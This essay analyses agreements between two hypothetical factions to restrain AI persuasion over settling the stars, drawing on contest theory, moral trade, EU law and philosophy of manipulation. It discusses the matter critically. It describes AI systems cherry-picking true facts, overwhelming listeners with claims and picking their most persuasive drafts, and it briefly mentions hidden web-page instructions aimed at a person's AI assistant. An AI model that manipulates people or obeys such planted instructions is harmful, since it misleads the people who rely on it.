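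This deal can work even if the parties are very overconfident. If Rebecca thought Christopher's charity achieved nothing, she would be comparing $1,000 for her campaign with $2,000 for Oxfam, and she would accept if she thought Oxfam did more than half as much good per dollar as her campaign.

Overconfidence does more damage when the agreement fixes each side's share. Suppose the factions are equally effective but each believes it has an advantage of 3 to 1. Each expects to net 56.25 from a contest over a prize of 100, so both refuse an even split. A side payment can't help, because each thinks the other should pay, and together they want 112.5. Both campaign and spend 18.75, which is what each expected the other to spend, so neither sees any sign of its mistake before the result. Each wins only half of the prize and nets 31.25, when it could have had 50 under the even split.

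Mutual overconfidence blocks every possible split once each side believes its advantage is more than 2.41 to 1. A faction could easily believe this. Ord suggests that people overrate their own campaigns because they think their arguments are stronger and so will persuade more people. A Conserver who is sure the stars should stay untouched will tend to expect fair-minded people to come to agree with her. But in the American election experiment, AI systems moved voters toward both Harris and Trump, so being right may not be much of an advantage.

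Tomasik lists overconfidence among his explanations for why opposed charities rarely agree to cancel out their spending. Groups might also only pretend to be confident, or the weaker one might not want to admit that its dollars buy less than its rival's. Some donors may give mainly to show which side they are on. Ord's remedy for unequal effectiveness, which works when the weaker side knows it is weaker, is to let donors name their own rate. For example, someone might agree to cancel each dollar against 80 cents for the opposing charity.

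The Conservers and Settlers have an advantage over the gun campaigners because they can measure how persuasive an AI system is. They could have a neutral tester try each system on a sample of people from neither faction, with a comparison group, as in the British experiments. This would correct an honest mistake, but it would not reveal a better system that one faction had kept back or predict how well either system would work on committed members.

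### Compromise against winner takes all

A restraint agreement keeps the factions at 50-50, but it doesn't determine what they do with equal influence. If whichever faction ends up larger decides everything, the agreement saves the resources they would have spent on persuasion but still leaves the outcome to chance. Tomasik argues for replacing that gamble with a compromise. In his example, deep ecologists and animal welfarists each have an expected value of 50 from a winner-take-all fight. In the settlement he imagines, the animal welfarists remove about 60 percent of the wild animals that suffer, starting with the ones the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals can do without. They also keep some copies of everything. Each side values this settlement at about 60 and gets it for certain.

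The extra 10 comes from diminishing returns. Both sides satisfy their most important concerns first, so the first half of what they want is worth more to them than the second half. Tomasik applies the argument to his own disagreement with people like the Settlers. He has significant reservations about human colonization of space, but he is willing to let others pursue it because they care about it so much. He hopes that in return they will take precautions against future suffering.

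Not every faction gains from compromise. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. For them, half of all matter would be worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so they would prefer an even chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. Factions that value each extra star system equally have no reason to prefer either option, unless they want different kinds of system. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect little gain from moral trade between factions with these linear values, and they think more people may come to hold such values once superintelligent AI helps them reflect.

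For factions like these, the only gain from restraint is the resources they save, which may be worth very little to them. The contest model assumes that campaign money has some other good use. If both factions cared only about their share of the stars and had nothing else to spend resources on, each would campaign with everything it had. Equal factions would each end up with half the stars with or without an agreement, and a faction with even a slight advantage would refuse to sign. A restraint agreement therefore needs a use for the savings that both factions value, as Oxfam might be for donors to opposing political campaigns. If the Settlers spent their savings on colony ships, the Conservers might be worse off than if the Settlers had kept spending on persuasion.

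### Signing before anyone knows who is stronger

The factions can agree more easily before they know their relative strength. Suppose one will be three times as effective as the other, and each has an even chance of being the stronger one. Each then expects 31.25 from the contest, the average of 56.25 and 6.25, while an even split guarantees 50. At 10 to 1 the average rises to about 41.7, but it stays below 50 at any ratio because the contest always uses up some of the prize. So if the factions value influence in this straightforward way, both should sign now, even if each suspects that it has a good chance of becoming far stronger than the other.

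Christiano makes a similar point about two people who are still talking when it becomes clear that one of them will be far more influential. Both would have preferred an early agreement to treat each other with respect, but they lose the chance once they see who has won. If they can't agree on details in time, he suggests they first promise not to look at the result of the competition until they have worked out a better agreement. He calls this idea pretty weird. It would be even harder for factions with millions of members, who would all have to avoid the news.

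A faction that expects to grow may also prefer to wait. Tomasik says that the movement to reduce wild animal suffering is small now but could grow significantly, so he wouldn't accept an early compromise that gave it too little. He compares this to a start-up refusing a buyout, and gives the example of Groupon, which turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that two years later.

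A faction that signs early and later finds it has a 3 to 1 advantage would gain by leaving the agreement. Penalties or the prospect of future dealings with its rival must therefore give it a reason to stay.

### People outside the deal

Both factions might gain at the expense of people who never signed. If the agreement protects only members, both factions could direct their campaigns at the undecided. This would also shrink the gains from signing. If undecided people held a third of all influence, each of two equal factions would still spend about 8 units competing for them.

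Other factions may have been too small to take part in the negotiations. Adding rivals makes a contest more wasteful. By Corchón's formula, ten equal factions would each spend 9 to win 10. A general agreement would therefore be more beneficial among many factions than between two, but more factions would have to join. Small factions might have good reason to refuse, because a group with 2 percent of the influence can grow only by persuading people, and a rule against persuasion would keep it at 2 percent. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise a related danger in the Forethought essay, that majorities may ban things that matter a great deal to a minority and very little to themselves.

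The worst effects of these agreements might fall on beings who cannot speak for themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many oppressed groups won better treatment partly by persuading others, which chickens can't do. Future digital minds might not do so either, if their designers make them content with servitude. Such beings depend on people who persuade others on their behalf. If the Conservers and Settlers both ignored digital minds, and every large faction had promised not to use AI persuasion on the others' members, advocates for digital minds would find it much harder to get a hearing.

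Ord thinks it very unlikely that such harms would outweigh the overall benefits of moral trade if people of all views take part, partly because many trades also help people who aren't part of them. That is plausible when Paul gives up meat, but less reassuring for an agreement that limits how people's views can change, because a group the agreement excludes would need persuasion to gain enough influence to be worth trading with.

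### What the model leaves out

The Tullock formula greatly exaggerates what a faction can win from a rival that has stopped campaigning. In the formula, if the Settlers spend nothing and the Conservers spend a penny, the Conservers win everything. *Inside the West Wing* (2022), a paper on lobbying, derives the formula from a model in which two sides produce evidence for an arbiter, who sees it imperfectly and picks whichever side looks better. She always notices when a side offers no evidence, and never picks it. Real members don't behave like this arbiter. Even on the generous estimate from the British experiments, one unanswered conversation with each Conserver would convert only about half of them.

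It may be more realistic to assume that only a tenth of total influence is open to persuasion. The 2.41 threshold stays the same, but everything else shrinks to a tenth. Equal factions would each gain 2.5 percent of total influence from restraint instead of 25, and at 3 to 1 the Conservers would need compensation of only about 0.6 percent. Whether 2.5 percent of humanity's influence over the stars is worth negotiating for depends on how many resources it would take to enforce the agreement.

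Under this formula, Ord's rule of canceling equal sums works for two donors among thousands, but not for whole factions that spend different amounts. If the Settlers were spending 10 and the Conservers 1, and each cut 1, the Conservers' share would fall from one eleventh to nothing. The factions would have to cut spending by the same percentage to keep their shares the same.

The model's estimate of how much factions would spend may also be wrong. It treats each faction as a single decision-maker, but as Corchón notes, members who volunteer time and money will be tempted to leave the work to others. Factions would then spend less on the contest, which would make restraint less valuable. In laboratory contests, however, people tend to spend more than the theory predicts. AI probably reduces free-riding, since one rich Settler can pay for a million conversations without asking anyone to volunteer.

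The basic model also leaves out trade after the contest. The factions might fight over influence first and then swap star systems, as Moorhouse and MacAskill hope they would. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues report earlier work in which a loser could buy the prize from a winner who valued it less. The prize then ended up with the rival who valued it more, but the rivals sometimes spent so much more on the contest that they were worse off overall. In Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues' own model, the largest possible loss is generally smaller when rivals can trade afterwards. Trade would still be a poor substitute for restraint, because the factions would already have spent resources on their campaigns.

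The formula's most important omission is that persuasion can inform people. The lobbying paper says that even bribery and intimidation could count as producing evidence in a loose sense, so the formula gives the same result for a good argument and a threat. Suppose that every unit either faction spends on persuasion also teaches both factions something that each values at m units. Equal factions then spend 25/(1 − m) each and net 50 − 25(1 − 2m)/(1 − m). This exceeds the 50 they get from restraint only if m is greater than one half, meaning that each unit spent on persuasion must teach each faction something worth more than half a unit.

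Economic theory doesn't settle whether rival campaigns would be that informative. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) cites some models in which competition makes persuaders reveal more and others in which it makes them reveal less. The most persuasive British AI models were less accurate, which suggests that a contest for converts would not favor the AIs that inform people best.

Tomasik thinks that whether both factions gain from restraint depends on how they persuade people. Two lobby groups that rely on deceptive images or smears would both benefit from cutting back, because whatever one side gains, the other loses. Groups that use evidence, logic or clear thought experiments may want to continue even if their effects on the polls cancel out, because many people are glad to be persuaded this way and society may become wiser.

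But Tomasik adds that the listener decides which methods are legitimate. He gives the example of Joe, a farmer who supports slavery and doesn't want anyone to change his mind, even by purely intellectual argument. Joe would consider any attempt underhanded. Tomasik suggests offering him something he wants, such as a couple of extra shirts, in return for letting people try to persuade him. If the Conservers felt the same way about any Settler argument, the Settlers could offer them something in return for a hearing.

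## What the agreement would forbid

Joe the farmer objects to any argument against slavery, but many people object only to lies and tricks. The Conservers and Settlers therefore have to decide what to ban, and they have at least five options. They could ban deception and manipulation. They could forbid AI to be more persuasive than a skilled human. They could require AI to communicate at human speed and length, without access to personal data. They could ban AI from contacting the other side's members uninvited. Or they could ban all communication between one side's AI and the other side's members.

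The same conversation can follow some of these rules and break others. Suppose the Settlers' AI reads a Conserver's public posts and learns that she opposes settlement because it might destroy alien microbes. It contacts her and tells her that it is an AI working for the Settlers. In 14 minutes it makes 37 claims, about as many as the AIs made per conversation in the British experiments, and all of them are true. Its main claim is that surveys of 400 nearby planets have found no trace of life. It leaves out that the surveys could not have detected life underground. By the end she is ready to change sides.

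### Deception and manipulation

A ban on techniques needs clear definitions. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence a person could in theory resist, and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. An AI persuades rationally if it gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It manipulates if it exploits their biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Deception, which creates false beliefs, is a form of manipulation.

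Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Daniel Susser and colleagues define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) uses their definition. On this view, a person persuaded by reasons understands why she changed her mind and endorses the change, while a manipulated person feels "played". But Michael Klenk has offered counterexamples to the covertness requirement. Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby counts as manipulation both influence that works outside a person's awareness and influence that stirs up emotions she is aware of but that go against her better judgement. The factions should probably leave covertness out of their definition. Otherwise the Settlers could frighten someone without breaking the agreement, as long as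 they announced it first.

The message about microbes is a borderline case. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the ways AI persuades, and the Settlers' AI did cherry-pick. But they also say that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice, because many conversations contain both. A fitness coach might cite proven health benefits and also shame a client about her body. Jones and Bergen suggest that there may be no clear line when someone uses facts selectively, as nearly all advocates do. If the agreement treated every omission of an unfavorable fact as manipulation, it would ban most advocacy.

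Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines manipulation and deception by a statement's effect instead of its method. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move a person's choice away from the one she would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has seen all the relevant public information and had enough time to think about it. It is deceptive if it does the same to her beliefs. Applying these definitions doesn't require anyone to work out what an AI intends, or to decide for her what is true or good. They also cover misleading truths, such as a politician saying that "some people" may pay higher taxes when he knows that everyone will. By this standard, the message is deceptive if the Conserver, knowing the limits of the surveys, would think life more likely than she did before the conversation.

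The definition works less well on the underlying question of what to do with the stars. Harder questions need more time to think, and some people propose thousands of years for this one. In the meantime, each faction will expect careful reflection to prove it right. A Settler who is sure that any well-informed Conserver would change her mind could regard even a frightening message as harmless, because it moves the Conserver towards the view she would reach anyway. Rivals who disagree about where reflection leads may still agree about which methods are unfair, so a definition based on method suits them better.

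### Legal definitions and company policies

EU law already bans some manipulative AI. Article 5 of the AI Act, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers AI that uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of "materially distorting" people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause someone "significant harm". A separate ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The 2026 amendments added bans on AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent and on child sexual abuse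 material, but did not change the wording on manipulation.

Parts of this law would suit a restraint agreement. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. The guidelines also cite a consumer-law finding by the EU's highest court that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a person's decision. That might cover the missing fact about underground life. The ban does not cover "lawful persuasion", which Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes as influence that is transparent and respects individual autonomy.

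The condition about significant harm does not suit the factions, though. The Commission means physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and a Conserver who becomes a Settler has probably suffered none of these. Article 5 would probably permit the message, then, even if the AI had lied about the surveys. The factions could keep most of the wording but would have to drop this condition, because each fears the conversion itself.

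The agreement could also borrow from company policies. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, asks them to help users make their own best decisions and to avoid "steering users with an agenda". The Settlers' AI has an agenda however honest it is, so this standard would rule out the message even with the missing fact restored. But OpenAI describes most of the Model Spec as guidelines that users and developers can override. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company wants models to follow instructions even when some people might disagree with the result, because it values autonomy and intellectual freedom. A Settler campaign might therefore be able to instruct one of these models to argue for settlement. The Conservers could not rely on the developer's defaults and would need a promise from the Settlers themselves.

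### What a ban on tricks would miss

A ban on deception and manipulation would probably leave most of AI's persuasive advantage intact, because that advantage seems to come from the number of facts the AI supplies, not from lies. Jones and Bergen point out that a language model has been exposed to far more facts and arguments than any one person. Without manipulating anyone, it can explain the greenhouse effect, which few people understand, or rebut an obscure version of a conspiracy theory that a human opponent has never heard of. The Settlers could follow the ban and still have an AI that argues better than any human.

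The factions could require more of their AIs than not lying. Owain Evans and colleagues proposed in 2021 that AI systems should avoid any falsehood they ought to have recognised, and that people should be able to question them. The Conserver could then ask whether she would change her mind if she researched the subject for a day, and the AI would have to admit that the surveys missed life underground. Tarsney thinks this is useful but not enough, because people often can't question an advertisement or a campaign message, many wouldn't think to ask the right questions, and a capable AI might subtly discourage those questions.

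A large number of true claims can mislead if one side picks them all. I think this is the best reply to people who would say that nobody needs protection from true and relevant information, such as the surveys the Conserver hadn't known about. Tarsney's example is a news channel that constantly reports crimes by members of one group, implying that the group is unusually criminal. When the persuader is human, audiences can partly adjust because they know how other people exaggerate, and people's roughly equal abilities limit how much they can exploit one another. He thinks neither safeguard is reliable against AI, so he wants stricter standards for AI than for humans.

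The speed of the claims might also matter. El-Sayed and colleagues write in a note that arguments in technical terms the listener can't understand are not rational persuasion and come closer to manipulation. They don't discuss speed, but 37 claims in 14 minutes might not count as rational persuasion for a similar reason if she has no time to weigh any of them. This would not apply if the Settlers put the same claims in a clear document that she read over a week.

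### A cap on strength

A cap on how persuasive the AIs may be would target what the factions fear without requiring them to define manipulation. The factions would need a human standard for the cap. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) warns that the uncontrolled spread of systems more persuasive than 99 percent of humans could seriously degrade public discussion. The British AIs may already have passed that level, since on average they moved opinion further than the best debater did. If the factions set the cap at the debaters' average, the effect of the Settlers' AI would have to fall by more than a third.

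The easiest way to comply would be to make weaker arguments. The Settlers could probably bring the microbe message under the cap by dropping two thirds of its claims, all of which are true, while still omitting the fact about underground life. The cap would also apply to corrections. If a false rumor spread among the Conservers that the Settlers planned to dismantle the Moon, the Settlers' AI could refute it no more persuasively than a good debater could.

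A cap on persuasiveness also limits only the average. A system that passes a test on ordinary people and topics might be much more persuasive on one subject with one kind of listener. For example, the Settlers' AI could pass the test and still be unusually persuasive to Conservers who worry about microbes.

### Limits on form

Limits on speed and length have the best experimental support, because they removed the AI's lead over coached debaters without anyone having to judge its arguments. They also restrict good arguments less than a cap on strength would, since the Settlers' AI could still make its best case, only more slowly, and any true claim could eventually reach the Conserver.

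The rule is weak if the limit applies to each conversation, because the Settlers' AI can come back every day until it has made all 37 claims and then repeat them. El-Sayed and colleagues worry that long relationships with an AI allow persuasion in steps too small to notice, and Jones and Bergen cite research in which mere exposure to a claim made it more believable. The limit would therefore have to cover everything one person hears from all the Settlers' systems combined. Slowness also gives the AI time to prepare. Burtell and Woodside note that AI can write many replies and choose the most persuasive, much as a politician might use a team of speechwriters. An AI that has to wait before it answers has time to do this, unlike a human debater in a live conversation.

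A ban on using personal data would have stopped the AI from learning about the microbes in advance. But it might have made the conversation worse, because the AI would have had to guess at the Conserver's reasons. El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in personalisation itself, and think that fitting sound arguments to the listener can even be a persuader's responsibility. They worry that it makes manipulation more effective, for instance by helping an AI find anxious people and frighten them. Judging by the British evidence, the Settlers would lose little by giving up tailoring. The ban should cover only information from outside the conversation, so that the AI can answer the Conserver if she mentions microbes herself.

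### No uninvited contact

Under a ban on unsolicited contact, the Settlers' AI breaks the agreement as soon as it contacts the Conserver, whatever it says. If the Conserver goes to the Settlers' website and asks their AI to make its case, it may make the same 37 claims. The rule keeps arguments available to people who want them and fits how people already use persuasive AI. El-Sayed and colleagues note that many people choose services that try to change their behaviour, such as coaching or weight management.

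The factions would have to define an invitation carefully. Otherwise the Settlers could run a popular astronomy assistant and treat any Conserver who started talking to it as having invited persuasion. Burtell and Woodside imagine an AI companion that asks its user whether he watched a political debate and then casts doubt on one of the candidates. The user chose to talk to the companion, but he did not ask for a political argument. An invitation should count only if the person knows whose AI it is and asks about the subject in dispute.

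Messages not addressed to anyone in particular are harder to classify. The Settlers could publish articles, put up posters or post on public forums where Conservers read. Banning all of this would keep the Settlers out of public life, but permitting it would let their AI write a million articles. Messages delivered by people are also hard to classify. El-Sayed and colleagues cover any AI text that a person could use word for word to persuade someone else, but not general advice about how to persuade. If the factions adopted this boundary, a Settler could take lessons from an AI and argue in her own words. That seems tolerable, since the British debaters still trailed the AI after practising with it.

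### Complete separation

Separation would stop the message even if the Conserver had invited it. It would also stop the Settlers' AI from offering the Conservers a trade, warning them about an asteroid or answering a factual question about planets. If the two factions shared a country, their members would have to use separate assistants, search engines and translation tools.

Burtell and Woodside explain that a total ban is hard to write because nearly anything might persuade someone of something. For example, the government of Thailand supports Thai restaurants abroad partly in the hope that diners will think better of the country. A ban that covered all of these routes would prohibit a large share of AI, and a narrower ban would be full of loopholes. Separation might suit communities that live far apart and have little to do with each other, but the Conservers and Settlers need to communicate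 because they have to make a decision together.

### Whom the agreement protects

Committed members are the obvious people to protect, but the factions need a way to identify them. If each faction drew up its own list, both would have a reason to include anyone who had ever attended a meeting, so it would be better for people to register themselves. The protection should belong to the member and not to the faction, so that she can waive it. Otherwise the Conservers' leaders could use the agreement to stop members from hearing arguments those members wanted to hear.

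Undecided people need some protection too, since both factions could otherwise turn their campaigns on them. A ban on deception and manipulation would protect them. A ban on contact would go too far, because undecided people need arguments to decide and a new movement can hardly grow without approaching strangers.

Children need more protection. The Commission describes them as highly impressionable and possibly unable to evaluate persuasive content critically, and it warns that exploitative AI could shape their values. The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerable people is broader than its ban on manipulation, because nobody has to show that the AI impaired an informed decision. The factions could agree to keep their AI away from each other's children, but that would not restrict what the Conservers' AI teaches Conserver children. An AI tutor that talks to a child every day for ten years might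 influence her far more than a rival could in a single conversation, and a faction that used such tutors could gain members within a generation. The two sides might therefore want the ban on manipulation to cover their own children too.

AI advisers are the easiest to overlook, because the definitions of manipulation are about people. Suppose the Conserver asks an AI assistant what to think about settlement. The Settlers could try to influence the assistant instead of her, for example by publishing thousands of articles where it searches or by hiding instructions to it in a web page. Tarsney writes that he trusts his navigation app so blindly that it could easily route him past particular billboards, and he expects people to rely on AI assistants similarly for many other tasks. The agreement should therefore treat influence on an adviser as influence on the person who relies on it. Hidden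 instructions would then count as manipulation, but articles for the general public would not, even if the assistant also reads them. Articles that only AI systems are likely to read would be a hard case.

### Warning one's own members

The Conservers would want to keep some AI for defense. Burtell and Woodside suggest that an AI trained to spot deceptive language could alert its user to problems in what another AI tells her. Tarsney proposes a similar "defensive system" that would add missing context to AI-generated statements and keep track of which systems regularly mislead. In the microbe example, it could add that the surveys did not look underground. He would also require AI-generated content to come with the name of the model, its instructions and its full unedited output, so the Conservers' system could check whether the Settlers had told their AI to leave that fact out.

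This might handle true but one-sided claims better than a cap on strength, because it adds information instead of removing it. But Tarsney wants such systems to be politically neutral and trained on feedback from a random sample of the population. A system that the Conservers trained themselves would have a strong incentive to find fault with sound Settler arguments too. An agreement about persuading the other side's members would not restrict it, because it would be talking to its own side. The factions could allow accurate warnings about specific messages and forbid campaigns that teach members to distrust everything the other side says. El-Sayed and colleagues already count alienating people from an outside group as a manipulative strategy.

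### Persuasion by accident

AI can persuade people without anyone wanting it to. Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion without reference to intent, partly because of cases like that of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Google did not intend this. Similarly, a general assistant that describes empty planets as "waiting" for people might make its users, who could include millions of Conservers, slightly more favorable to settlement.

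If the agreement covered only deliberate persuasion, the Settlers could train an assistant to lean their way and call it an accident, but if it covered every effect, neither faction could offer a general assistant. The Commission's guidelines take a position in between, exempting incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent and reduce significant harm. A restraint agreement could likewise require each faction to test its assistants for a slant on the disputed question and correct any it finds. An assistant that answers Conservers differently from everyone else would be more suspicious than one with the same slant for everyone. Jones and Bergen make a related distinction between a system that misleads people by mistake and one that does so selectively, when its instructions or rewards favor it.

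### The five rules compared

The factions could combine several rules, since no single rule does everything they need. A ban on deception and manipulation could protect everyone, including undecided people. Registered members could also be protected from uninvited contact, with limits on speed and length when they ask to hear the other side. The Conserver could still learn about the surveys, but she would have to ask, and the pace would give her time to think. A cap on the strength of arguments would add little protection and would give the factions a reason to argue badly.

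| Rule | Stops | Permits | Leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deception or manipulation | Lies, hidden influence, playing on fears | Any number of true and relevant claims | Whether leaving out facts counts, as in the microbe message |
| No more persuasive than a skilled human | The microbe message at full strength, and some honest corrections | Weak lies and weak tricks | Which humans, listeners and topics set the standard |
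| Human speed and length, no outside personal data | Floods of claims, and targeting based on a person's posts | Slow lies, and the AI's best arguments | Whether the limit covers repeated conversations |
| No uninvited contact with members | The microbe message, because the AI started the conversation | Any argument a member asks for, including a misleading one | What counts as an invitation, and whether public articles count as contact |
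| Complete separation | All direct communication from one side's AI to the other's members | Human conversation, and each side's AI talking to its own members | Shared assistants, AI advisers, and people who repeat an AI's words |

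## Whether respect requires restraint, and whether it depends on reciprocity

The factions could write any of these rules into an agreement, but they may already have a duty to each other to follow some of them. If it is wrong to lie to a Conserver about alien microbes, the Settlers shouldn't do it even without an agreement. That affects what either side can fairly ask for in return for restraint, and what the Conservers may do if the Settlers break the agreement.

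### Respect for a person's judgement

The usual argument for such a duty begins with Immanuel Kant's formula of humanity, which tells people to treat others always as ends and never merely as means. On a common reading, you treat someone merely as a means if you involve her in a plan that she couldn't agree to if she understood it. Suppose the Settlers' AI invents an approaching asteroid to frighten a Conserver into supporting colonies. The plan works only while she doesn't know about it, so she can't have agreed to it.

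In a 1977 article, Stephen Darwall distinguished two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is admiration for someone's character or abilities, and some people earn more of it than others. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding how to treat them. A Settler who thinks a Conserver reasons terribly may have no appraisal respect for her, but he still owes her recognition respect, so her bad reasoning doesn't entitle him to trick her.

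Marshall's *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* distinguishes two kinds of recognition respect, rationality respect and agency respect. Rationality respect means engaging with people as fellow reasoners, which includes being open to learning from them. Agency respect means not interfering with what they are trying to do, even when it is foolish. Kant would think that someone who spends every weekend watching kitten videos is neglecting a duty to improve himself, but this neglect gives nobody else the right to interrupt him.

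Marshall thinks persuasion is manipulative, at least on the face of it, if it misleads someone and the persuader sees her as a psychological subject instead of a fellow reasoner. He applies this to a widely admired method of canvassing. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied canvassers who talked to voters for about ten minutes, listened without judging them and shared personal stories. The conversations reduced hostility towards transgender people and undocumented immigrants for several months. Marshall thinks the cause may well justify the method, but he points out that the canvassers seem open-minded when they aren't, and don't disclose their training in the psychological power of stories.

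Persuasive AI can come close to this even if everything it says is true. A system that sends the most persuasive of several draft replies, as one in the British experiments did, chooses its words for their effect on the listener. Marshall finds it plausible that treating people this way can be manipulation even without deception.

### Honest argument that overwhelms

Respect may also limit honest argument. *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (Tsai, 2014) argues that offering someone reasons can be paternalistic. *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026), a dissertation that disputes this, sets out Tsai's three conditions: the persuader distrusts the other person's ability to gather and weigh evidence for her own good, conveys this distrust to her, and intrudes on her thinking so that she can't engage with the reasons independently. In Tsai's example, Claire has a month to choose between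 law school and a philosophy PhD. Her father Peter, who wants her to choose law, presents her that same evening with income statistics, placement data and testimonials. Even if all of it is accurate, the decision becomes less her own.

An AI that makes 37 claims in 14 minutes resembles Peter, but Peter is worried about Claire, whereas the Settlers mainly want the Conserver's share of influence over the stars. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning roughly that the persuader interferes in someone's inquiry to improve that person's knowledge. The Settlers' campaign for converts doesn't fit that description either.

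Galley relies on the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's broader account of paternalism, in which taking over something properly under someone else's control can be paternalistic even when the motive isn't that person's welfare. In her example, a man at a talk starts to ask a question, and an excited colleague interrupts and puts it better than he could. An AI that answers in under a second could similarly state a Conserver's doubt more clearly than she can, and then resolve it, before she has finished thinking it through.

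Davis (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that honest argument can be disrespectful, but thinks it is wrong because it goes against the person's will. If so, whether the person invited the argument matters more than its speed. The same 37 claims would wrong a Conserver who wanted to work out the question alone, but not one who had asked for them. Davis's view seems to protect Joe, the farmer who refuses to hear any argument against slavery. Marshall's view makes an exception for cases like his, because the presumption against interfering can give way when someone's aims wrong other people. The exception is less useful between the factions, since each may think the other's aims are wrong.

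Marshall's own argument applies to an even wider range of honest persuasion than Tsai's. He assumes that people keep many political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as staying close to their friends, while taking pride in having reasoned their way to them. A Settler arguing with such a Conserver can ignore her personal reasons, which is insensitive. He can tell her that she holds her beliefs to please her friends, which is insulting. Or he can quietly shape his case around her need to belong, which is manipulative.

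Marshall describes himself as pro-persuasion and admits that the psychological evidence for his assumption is open to doubt. He claims only that there is a presumption against political persuasion. Consent or a good enough cause can defeat it, though the persuader sometimes still has something to apologise for.

Consent may not be enough, however. Marshall imagines a man at a public booth who invites passers-by to change his mind about the Moon landing. A skilled persuader who took apart his whole view of the world, ignoring signs that this was devastating him, would still be insensitive, because the man may not have realised what he was agreeing to lose. People who invite a superhuman persuader to make its case might often be in the same position.

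Galley replies to Tsai that distrusting someone, conveying that distrust and intruding are all matters of degree. In Galley's view, Peter went wrong by bringing too much evidence too early, by being too sure of himself and by refusing to let Claire persuade him in return. If he had thought that she might have missed one article, and had been willing to hear her case for philosophy, he would have done nothing objectionable.

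An AI campaigner can adjust how much it argues, when, and in what tone, but it is harder to make it open to persuasion. A Settler who argues with a Conserver may come to doubt her own position. The Settlers' AI can concede a point to a Conserver, but if it is instructed to argue for settlement, nothing she says will change what it argues tomorrow or what the Settlers do. The Settlers could partly fix this by having the AI pass on good objections to the people who decide the faction's policy, and by publishing their replies.

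### Leaving out true facts

The microbe message left out that the surveys couldn't detect life underground. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes a similar case. Anna and Bob are discussing abortion, and Anna knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob warier of her pro-choice position. She thinks he would be wrong to draw that conclusion, so she leaves them out.

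Breakey calls this rational manipulation. Anna sincerely believes her conclusion and uses only true premises, but she wrongs Bob in three ways. He hasn't consented to a discussion in which she filters the evidence. She replaces his judgement about what is relevant with her own. She also weakens his control over his own life, since he will make choices based on the belief she has steered him towards. Breakey argues that even someone who reasons much better has no right to control another person's thoughts, because each person's reason exists to govern their own life. The Settlers therefore couldn't excuse the omission by pointing out that their AI reasons better than the Conserver does.

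However, a one-sided case isn't rational manipulation if the listener has a compelling reason to expect one, as people do from lawyers, salespeople and politicians. The Settlers' AI told the Conserver whom it worked for, so it may have been acting as an open advocate. But Breakey also notes that persuaders do better when they seem like honest brokers, and that rational manipulation remains possible when expectations are unclear. Expectations are unclear when an AI names its sponsor in its first message and then sounds like a patient teacher for 14 minutes. An astronomy assistant that left out the same fact without mentioning the Settlers would clearly be engaging in rational manipulation.

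Breakey also accepts that a persuader may leave things out for lack of time, though not in a long or repeated discussion. That excuse is weak for an AI that writes much faster than a person.

In a draft paper, *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna considers what might be wrong with AI persuasion that uses only sincere arguments, and finds little wrong with a single conversation. Someone who changes her mind about taxes because a chatbot gave her good arguments is responding to evidence. He is more worried about the total supply of arguments. Only a few companies can afford to build these systems, so they could decide which arguments most people hear, even if every argument is sincere.

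If he is right, a Conserver has little to complain about in any one honest conversation, and the problem comes from having a million of them. Respect for her as a reasoner is then a stronger reason for banning lies and secret omissions than for limiting the number of conversations.

### Selling what one already owes

If respect already forbids the Settlers to manipulate the Conservers, a promise not to do it gives the Conservers nothing new. The Settlers can't fairly charge for it, just as a neighbour can't fairly charge you $20 for not stealing your bicycle. An English court reasoned similarly in *Stilk v Myrick* (1809). A captain had promised his crew extra wages to sail home after two sailors deserted, and the court ruled that he owed them nothing extra because they already had a duty to work the ship.

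If the factions owe each other nothing, the Settlers can offer their restraint as part of a bargain. But then the agreement isn't based on respect, and each faction has reason to sign only if it gains. A faction with a 3 to 1 advantage could refuse without doing anything wrong.

In the contest model, the Conservers would want at least 6.25 to accept an even split when their advantage is 3 to 1. But suppose part of that advantage comes from manipulation, and honest methods alone would give them 2 to 1. An even split would then already be better for them than an honest contest, so they would have no claim to compensation.

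Ord compares trades with what would happen without a deal, not with what ought to happen. If the Conservers really would manipulate people, the Settlers would still be better off giving them 6.25, but only in the sense that someone may be better off paying a ransom.

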